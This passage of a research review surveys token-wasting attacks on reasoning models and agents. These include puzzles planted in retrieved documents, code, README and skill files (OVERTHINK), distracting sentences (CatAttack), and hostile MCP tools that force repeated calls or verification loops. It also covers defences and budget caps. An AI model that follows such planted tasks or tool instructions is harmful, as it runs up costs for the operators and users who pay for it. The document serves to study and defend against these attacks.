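An attacker can also waste an agent's tokens by giving it extra work. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed an unrelated problem in a document that a reasoning model reads before answering a question. The model worked through the problem, then usually answered the question as well as it did without the extra problem. A 2026 version of the paper added newer models and coding agents.

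Model providers charge for reasoning tokens but often hide the reasoning. The company running a chatbot pays for the tokens, while its users typically pay a flat fee or nothing. If the answer is right, nobody has an obvious reason to look for a problem.

### An unrelated problem in a retrieved document

Let *R*(*q*, *z*) be the number of reasoning tokens a model writes for question *q* with document *z*. The attacker looks for an altered document *z*\* that maximizes the average of *R*(*q*, *z*\*), counting only cases where the answer stays about the same. Without that condition, wrong or strange answers would alert the user.

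Problems that people find hard don't always produce the most reasoning. Three models used an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles and about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily a model can check its steps. In Sudoku, it can try a digit, find a conflict in the row, and go back to try another. Each check is simple and has a clear result, so the model always has something more to try. In an olympiad problem, a model that can't tell whether a step is right has less reason to go back.

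This is a hypothesis, and the size of the gap depends on the model. OpenAI's o1 used over three times as many tokens on Sudoku as on the olympiad problems, but DeepSeek-R1 used only about a third more. If the hypothesis is right, it may also limit the effect of a doubtful tone, since a question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer, for example, has only two or three steps to recheck.

Kumar and colleagues' main experiments used Markov decision processes, which are small systems of states and rewards. The model has to calculate the expected future reward from each state, which takes many short sums.

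### Added tokens and token multiples

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on 100 FreshQA questions about facts that can change over time and 100 SQuAD questions about single Wikipedia passages. They also used 150 questions from MuSR, which are multi-hop problems based on stories. The table gives the results for o1, with the added tokens calculated by subtraction.

| Task | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, with puzzle | Added | Token multiple | Accuracy |
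|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 | 91% to 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 | 100% to 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 | 74% to 72% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 | 34% to 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 | 56% to 64% |

The puzzle added about the same number of tokens whatever the question. The 46-fold increase on SQuAD was the largest in the paper mostly because those questions normally need so little reasoning. When an attack adds a fixed amount of work, the number of added tokens is more informative than the multiple.

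The size of the increase also depends on which tokens the researchers count. The FreshQA documents are long, so o1 read about 7,300 tokens per question even without the attack. If we count everything the model read and wrote, the 13-fold increase becomes 1.9-fold.

Kumar and colleagues report that reasoning on the three MuSR tasks became up to 11, 8 and 7 times as long. These figures are for Grok, but their table shows a 12-fold increase for o4-mini on object placement. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled on these tasks, so it probably ignored the puzzle in most cases.

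They conclude that the attack preserves accuracy. That is nearly true on FreshQA and SQuAD, where the average loss was about one percentage point. On MuSR, accuracy fell in 21 of 27 model-task combinations, and the average loss on the murder mysteries was 5.6 points. With 50 questions per task, no single drop is strong evidence, but the pattern suggests that a long digression somewhat harms multi-hop reasoning.

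Kumar and colleagues also argue that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude 3.7 wrote about 1,700 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 3,600 on FreshQA, up from 2,200 for the older o3-mini. But on SQuAD, GPT-5 wrote 2,900 and o3-mini wrote 4,900, so the trend depends on the dataset.

In the tests on coding agents, the puzzle was in a project's code, its README file or a skill file that the agent loads. The tests used 30 attacked samples of each type. Reasoning rose up to 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, and all the finished programs passed their tests. The abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold, but that figure is not in the results table.

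Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three agents, but they base this on reasoning tokens. With a poisoned skill file, its other output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, a slightly larger increase than Codex's. Counts of reasoning tokens also leave out the extra programs that the agents sometimes wrote to solve the puzzle.

### Filtering and paraphrasing

Kumar and colleagues tried three security filters, and none flagged the puzzles. They also tested two defences on MuSR, having another model either filter or paraphrase each document first. They tested both against a general-purpose puzzle and one adapted to the document's subject.

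| Defence | Puzzle | Token multiple | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean document | None | 1.0 | 60% |
| Filtering | Adapted | 0.8 | 30% |
| Filtering | General | 6 | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Adapted | 1.5 | 40% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 0.5 | 50% |

With the general puzzle, the extra reasoning remained after filtering, and none of the answers addressed the user's question. The filter probably kept the puzzle and removed the story.

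Paraphrasing prevented most of the extra reasoning, although Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points with paraphrasing, but it is unclear how much of that loss the attack caused, because they don't report accuracy on clean documents after paraphrasing. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample. The 100% accuracy listed for the undefended attack is probably an error, since it is well above the clean score.

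Setting o1 to reason less cuts the cost of an attacked run by about half, but the puzzle still lengthens reasoning by a similar multiple. At the low setting, the puzzle raised reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940, about 14 times as many. At the high setting, it raised reasoning from 810 tokens to 10,180, about 13 times as many.

### Irrelevant sentences that cause errors

CatAttack is closer to a change of tone because it doesn't give the model a second problem to solve. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three sentences to maths problems: general advice about saving money, trivia about cats, or a question asking whether the answer might be close to a certain number.

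They report that the sentences tripled DeepSeek-R1's error rate on 225 problems, from 1.5% to 4.5%. However, the 4.5% figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in one run without the sentences, three such runs would produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems, so the comparison may not show any effect.

The results for single sentences are more useful. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, the advice about saving raised it 1.7-fold, and the trivia about cats left it unchanged. But according to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. At these error rates, doubling means about three more wrong answers.

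With an added sentence, 28% of R1's responses and 26% of o1's were also more than one and a half times their original length. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often this happens when a model answers the unchanged problem twice, so random variation could explain part of the increase.

Kumar and colleagues tested CatAttack on o1 with FreshQA questions. Reasoning rose from about 920 tokens to 1,610, and accuracy fell from 100% to 80%. Their own puzzle raised reasoning to 13,500 tokens with no loss of accuracy. CatAttack was designed for maths problems, so FreshQA is a hard test for it, but its irrelevant text evidently lengthens reasoning much less than an additional task such as the puzzle.

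Automatic rewriting can change a problem's meaning even when the edits are checked automatically. In the search for these sentences, a language model edited the problems, and a self-critique step checked whether their meaning stayed the same. But when people examined the 114 edited problems that R1 got wrong, only 60% had kept their original meaning.

### Tools that keep an agent busy

Many agents use tools that third parties publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. A hostile tool can return new text each time the agent calls it, which gives an attacker many chances to prolong a run.

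In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from Zhou and Wang, altered tools to return the correct result only after the agent had made several calls and written long filler text in each. Because the result was correct, the agent could still finish its task. On one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B wrote an average of 81,830 tokens, up from 260, while its success rate fell only from 98.1% to 96.2%. Success rates for most of the other models fell more, typically by 5 to 20 percentage points.

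As with SQuAD, the largest multiple came from the smallest baseline. Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 tokens per task, and its multiple was 658. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, but its multiple on the same tasks was 95.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OverThink puzzles, but they put them in the user's request because their tasks had no retrieved documents. The puzzles raised Qwen-3-32B's output from 638 tokens to 8,743, but Llama's only from 260 to 389. This is consistent with the idea that the puzzle attack requires a model that reasons at length. The results are weaker evidence about which attack is stronger, since a model should pay more attention to its user than to a web page.

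In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 simple tools to an agent's usual ones. Some made the agent repeat text, some gave it side tasks, and others sent it through stages of checking and refinement that led back to the start. The last kind resembles over-verification because the agent keeps rechecking its own answer, but here it is following explicit instructions from the tool.

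Under attack, the ReAct agents used up to 14.6 times as many tokens as normal. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, most models' accuracy changed little, though DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 70% to 27%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three models' accuracy fell from 30–41% to below 10%. Their scores without the attack were already low for such easy tasks, so the agent design may have been part of the problem.

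A commercial-style coding agent used 5.5 to 142 times as many tokens, but this test covered only seven problems. Some runs ended only when they exhausted their budgets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents can also enter such loops after harmless requests.

Lee and colleagues tested NoWait, a defence directly relevant to tone because it prevents a model from writing words such as "wait", "maybe", "check" and "verify". It did not reliably stop the loops, and one model still used 15 times its normal number of tokens. This makes sense if the loops come from the tools' instructions rather than the model's own hesitation. Testing NoWait with a document that expresses doubt would help show whether hesitant words prolong the agent's work. However, NoWait can also reduce accuracy. On clean GPQA questions, Kimi-K2-Thinking's score fell from 73% to 31% with it.

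### Comparing an extra task with a change of tone

A tool's output can also cost money long after the call that produced it, because the model rereads it at every later step. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies denial-of-wallet attacks that exploit this to run up a victim's bill. Its largest figure is 14,293, which is a different kind of ratio from the others.

| Experiment | Tokens counted | Baseline | Largest ratio |
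|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning | Same question, clean document | 46 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Everything the model wrote | Same task, honest tool | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues, ReAct | Everything read and written | Same task, normal tools | 14.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, coding agent | Everything read and written | Same task, normal tools | 142 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Everything read | First model call of the same session | 14,293 |

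Zhang and colleagues divide the amount of text the model reads in a whole session by the amount in its first call. This ratio is large for any long run, even without an attack. For example, a normal ten-step run that starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 200 per step has a ratio of 19. Their dollar figures allow a better comparison. The median attacked session cost about $0.72 and the median normal session about $0.01, a ratio of roughly 50, although there were only nine normal sessions.

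All these multiples except CatAttack's are larger than the two- to threefold increases that Zhou and Wang report for doubtful documents. But the studies also set different limits on their agents. Zhou and Wang stopped theirs after ten steps, while Lee and colleagues allowed 1,000 turns, with up to 20 tool calls in each.

The more important difference is that a planted puzzle, or a tool that requires another call, gives the agent a new task that takes extra tokens to do. A doubtful tone adds no task, so it can waste tokens only by changing the agent's judgement of whether it has checked enough. The success of OverThink therefore shows that a model can do a great deal of useless work and still answer correctly, but it is not evidence that tone can cause this.

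An extra task would also be easier to spot in a trace than extra steps on the original question. If the question is about a film director, a Sudoku puzzle would stand out more than another search for the director's birth date.

### Spending limits and unfinished work

The simplest defence is a cap on tokens, tool calls or spending. An agent that can write at most *M* tokens per response and take at most *n* turns can write at most *nM* tokens in total. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, *M* was 16,384 and the attack used about six calls, which gives a maximum of roughly 98,000 tokens. The highest average under attack was about 90,000. Tighter caps reduced token use, but the attack usually still worked and used most of what the cap allowed.

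A cap also stops legitimate work that takes long. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 of their longer workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. In another test, an agent with a fixed budget of $0.10 completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 as it reached verified milestones.

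Some or all of that improvement may have come from the extra money. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed budget of $0.16, which might have let the agent finish just as many tasks. With milestones, an attacker can't unlock more money by keeping the agent busy, but these 24 tasks included no attacks.

Deleting old tool results saves money too, but can remove facts the agent needs. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 2 of 12 when the system deleted those results. When it replaced them with short summaries of the facts, agents completed 10 of 12 with one model provider and 11 of 12 with another. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21% to 30% more than summarising it.

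These limits are much better suited to stopping puzzles and loops than a change of tone. Zhou and Wang's doubtfully worded page added about 2,200 tokens to an average ReAct run, which a cap that leaves room for hard questions would usually allow. Zhang and colleagues also tested an alarm for sudden growth in what the model reads, but it ignores any step that adds less than 2,000 tokens.

A budget tied to progress might work better, because an agent that repeats a search without learning anything would reach no new milestone. But the software running the agent would need to verify progress. Zhang and colleagues could do this because they had defined the milestones and correct answers in advance, which a developer can't do for a question whose answer is unknown.

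## Excess searching when nobody is attacking

Agents also do useless work when nobody has tampered with what they read. Showing that a doubtful tone wastes tokens therefore requires knowing how many tokens an agent wastes anyway and how much its token use varies between runs of the same task.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

To study over-searching, Xie and colleagues assembled 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, some have a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out necessary information (the capital of "Georgia"). The right response to these is to abstain, for example by saying nobody knows or asking what the user meant.

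Nine models answered the questions with and without access to Wikipedia. The paper reports that search raised answer accuracy by a relative 24.0% and lowered correct abstention by a relative 12.8%, which are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The 7.0-point drop is slightly too large, because the paper gives an average abstention rate of 54.7% without search, while its rows for the nine models average 53.6%. The table uses the figures from those rows.

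| Models | Correct answers, without and with search | Correct abstentions, without and with search | Tokens per correct answer, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 55.5%, 68.8% | 53.6%, 47.7% | 382, 765 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0%, 54.2% | 60.8%, 27.5% | 133, 462 |
| The other eight | 58.0%, 70.7% | 52.7%, 50.2% | 413, 803 |

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. For the other eight models, search lowered abstention by only 2.5 points on average. Tokens per correct answer, however, rose for every model.

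Much of that extra searching improved the answers. When Xie and colleagues cut off searches one at a time, they found that six of the models had averaged 0.62 searches per question they got right, when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one unnecessary search for every four of those questions.

Another test varied the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. The model's accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones, so its accuracy over all the questions stopped improving at three. Tokens per correct answer rose from 4,661 with a limit of three to 9,120 with a limit of 19. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same model used 1,020 tokens per correct answer with a limit of ten, so the trend is more informative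 than the values.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the tokens used per correct answer, from 517 to 1,492. Answer accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, a difference of about three questions, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. These two changes could be due to chance.

### Noise, missing answers and earlier questions

Xie and colleagues then changed the documents and the instructions for six of the models.

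| Condition | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025, ordinary prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |
| Prompt that allows abstaining | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Prompt with examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
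| Check for answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Ten added documents per question saying it has no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Noisy text made a correct answer 3.6 times as expensive and barely changed accuracy. Zhou and Wang's doubtful documents produced the same pattern with a smaller increase, but here nobody was attacking. The extra cost isn't necessarily a sign of over-verification, because another search may save the answer when the first results are useless. Longer passages could also account for some of the cost, since the measure counts the text a model reads.

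Telling a model that it may decline to answer cut the cost by 24% and raised abstention by ten points, but lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points. A developer's standing instructions can therefore change how much a model searches, so a test of how tone affects searching has to keep those instructions fixed.

Documents that express uncertainty may also make a model stop. When everything retrieved for an unanswerable question suggested that no answer existed, the six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when everything seemed to support an answer. Questions whose documents contain such warnings may be easier to recognise as unanswerable, and deliberately adding warnings raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Still, Zhou and Wang expect doubt to prolong a search, whereas here it was associated with giving up. A doubtful page might do either, depending on whether the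 agent treats the question as answerable.

Earlier questions in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same test question. The model became less willing to abstain after answerable questions, while its abstention rate held steady or improved slightly after unanswerable ones. Longer conversations used more compute in both cases, which is partly unavoidable because the model rereads the conversation.

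### Why low effort can mean more overthinking

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that more reasoning leads to more waste. They studied agents repairing real software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports with tests that check each repair. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback, for instance by running a test.

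Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each trace and scored it from 0 to 10. It looked for long planning with little action, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, and quitting based on a prediction. Its scores agreed well with those of four experts on 20 traces.

OpenAI's o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.77 at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high effort. The paper calls this a 35% difference, but its own figures give 14%, which is small given standard deviations of about 3. At high effort, o1 solved 29.1% of problems for $1,400, compared with 21.0% for $400 at low effort, so each solved problem cost about 2.5 times as much. High effort was therefore more wasteful in these runs by cost per correct result, although the overthinking score suggests slightly more waste at low effort.

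Both can be true because the two measures count different behaviour. The table applies them to an agent looking up when a footbridge opened.

| What the agent does | Over-searching | Overthinking score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same search, reading the result each time | Yes | Low |
| Writes a long plan and searches for nothing | No | High |
| Guesses what a search would find and answers | No | High |

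Cuadron and colleagues count haste (the last row) as a form of overthinking. Their scoring guide would hardly penalise over-verification (the first row). Its example of a perfect score of 0 is a model that keeps retrying similar configurations and waits for feedback between attempts.

Cuadron and colleagues use "analysis paralysis" to mean planning without acting, while Zhou and Wang use it for an agent that can't stop searching. The overthinking score measures the first problem, so a researcher who used it to test a page that expresses doubt might wrongly conclude that the page had improved the agent's behavior.

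The score seems to measure something useful about software agents. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, it solved 27.3% of the problems for a total of $800.

### Correct answers lost through further reasoning

Extra checking can also lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Once a model has reached the right answer, they call the remaining reasoning verbose overthinking if the model keeps that answer and harmful overthinking if it ends with a wrong one.

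Most of the tests involved images, but two models also answered text-only questions. On GPQA's hard science questions, Qwen3 finished with the right answer 55.8% of the time. On another 22.1% of the questions, it reached the right answer earlier but didn't finish with it. The same happened to InternS1 on 20.3% of the questions. On competition maths, each model lost the right answer on a third of the questions. The maths percentages are all multiples of one twelfth for Qwen3 and one eighteenth for InternS1, which suggests very small samples.

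The GPQA figures probably overstate the harm. Those questions have four options, and Qwen3's chains averaged about 125 lines, so a model that doesn't know the answer and wavers between options will often land on the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their image tests, harmful overthinking was more common when questions had no list of options (24% of solved samples against 11%). This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much of the GPQA loss is due to luck. A developer also couldn't recover all the lost answers, because stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct.

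A practical rule is to stop reasoning once the answer has stayed the same for several lines. With a threshold of five lines, this roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The paper also reports that the share of lost answers rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which can't be right by its own definition. Accuracy plus lost answers is the share of questions the model ever got right, and that total rises from 76.6% to 82.7% in the reported figures, although cutting the reasoning short can't increase it.

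When a document sounded doubtful, Zhou and Wang's agents did twice as much work but lost only one or two correct answers per hundred. The loss should have been larger if extra reasoning hurt them as much as it seems to hurt accuracy on GPQA. Looking up a fact again, such as a date, may be safer than reasoning about it again because the page still shows the same date.

### Runaway loops without an attacker

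Some agents can keep going because nothing in their code stops them. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool indefinitely. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects (0.7%). They analyzed only the code and did not observe any agents running indefinitely.

Seventeen of the loops retry after an error without a limit. In one project, a planner asks a model for a plan, discards any reply the program can't parse, and asks again until it gets one that parses. Sixteen of the loops keep making tool calls, and 14 are conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns.

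In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop ends only when the model's own output signals that it has finished, so a doubtful tone could do the most damage there. Zhou and Wang's agents were limited to ten steps, so their experiment can't show how much damage it would do without a limit.

Some loops have cost users money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports on 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations. Retry loops were the largest group in the paper's wider catalogue, which also includes feature requests and known design gaps.

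Khan found the cases by searching for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and warns that they can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. The cases do show that a large bill is poor evidence of an attack. An investigator would also need the agent's trace, and even that might show only the agent repeating itself.

### How large an effect has to be

Smaller variation is a bigger problem for experiments. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. The expensive runs were hardly more accurate, and in them the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. So the doubling of tokens with little change in accuracy that Zhou and Wang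 report for ReAct is about the same as the ordinary difference between the cheapest and most expensive runs on one problem.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) provides a way to separate the two. Smékal gave Kimi K3 five software tasks, described each in 12 ways, and ran every combination 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. The cost of identical runs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of runs fell within a factor of 1.34 of the usual cost. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which fits the result from Bai and colleagues.

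This makes it possible to estimate how many runs a test of tone needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the token count, which is ln 1.34 ≈ 0.29 here. If researchers run *n* questions *r* times with the original page and *r* times with the altered one, chance alone will usually keep the average token multiple within a factor of

exp(1.96σ√(2/*nr*))

of its true value, where the average is geometric.

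| Questions | Runs of each version | Margin from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Factor of 2.25 |
| 1 | 15 | Factor of 1.23 |
| 100 | 1 | Factor of 1.08 |
| 500 | 1 | Factor of 1.04 |

A single pair of traces therefore proves nothing, even if the second is twice as long. An average doubling over 100 questions would be far outside ordinary variation, so this objection would not apply to Zhou and Wang's result if they used that many.

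The margins assume that search agents vary about as much as Smékal's coding agent, and they may vary more. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between repeated runs of GPT-5.4 on four kinds of task, including question answering with search. It also reports that token use on the same task can differ more than tenfold. If one run in 100 is 30 times the normal length and the rest are normal, the arithmetic mean rises by 29%, which is another reason to report medians. Repeating the same few questions isn't enough, because a page may affect some questions much more than others.

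Smékal's results also support using a neutral rewrite as a control. Cutting a full task description down to a short account of what the user wants raised spending by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task, with no measurable change in how many tasks the agent solved. The short version hadn't been written to sound doubtful, but it left out information that the agent then had to work out.

A convincing study would therefore test the agent on the same questions with every version of a page, several times each. It should include some unanswerable questions, where doubt might save tokens by leading the agent to abstain.
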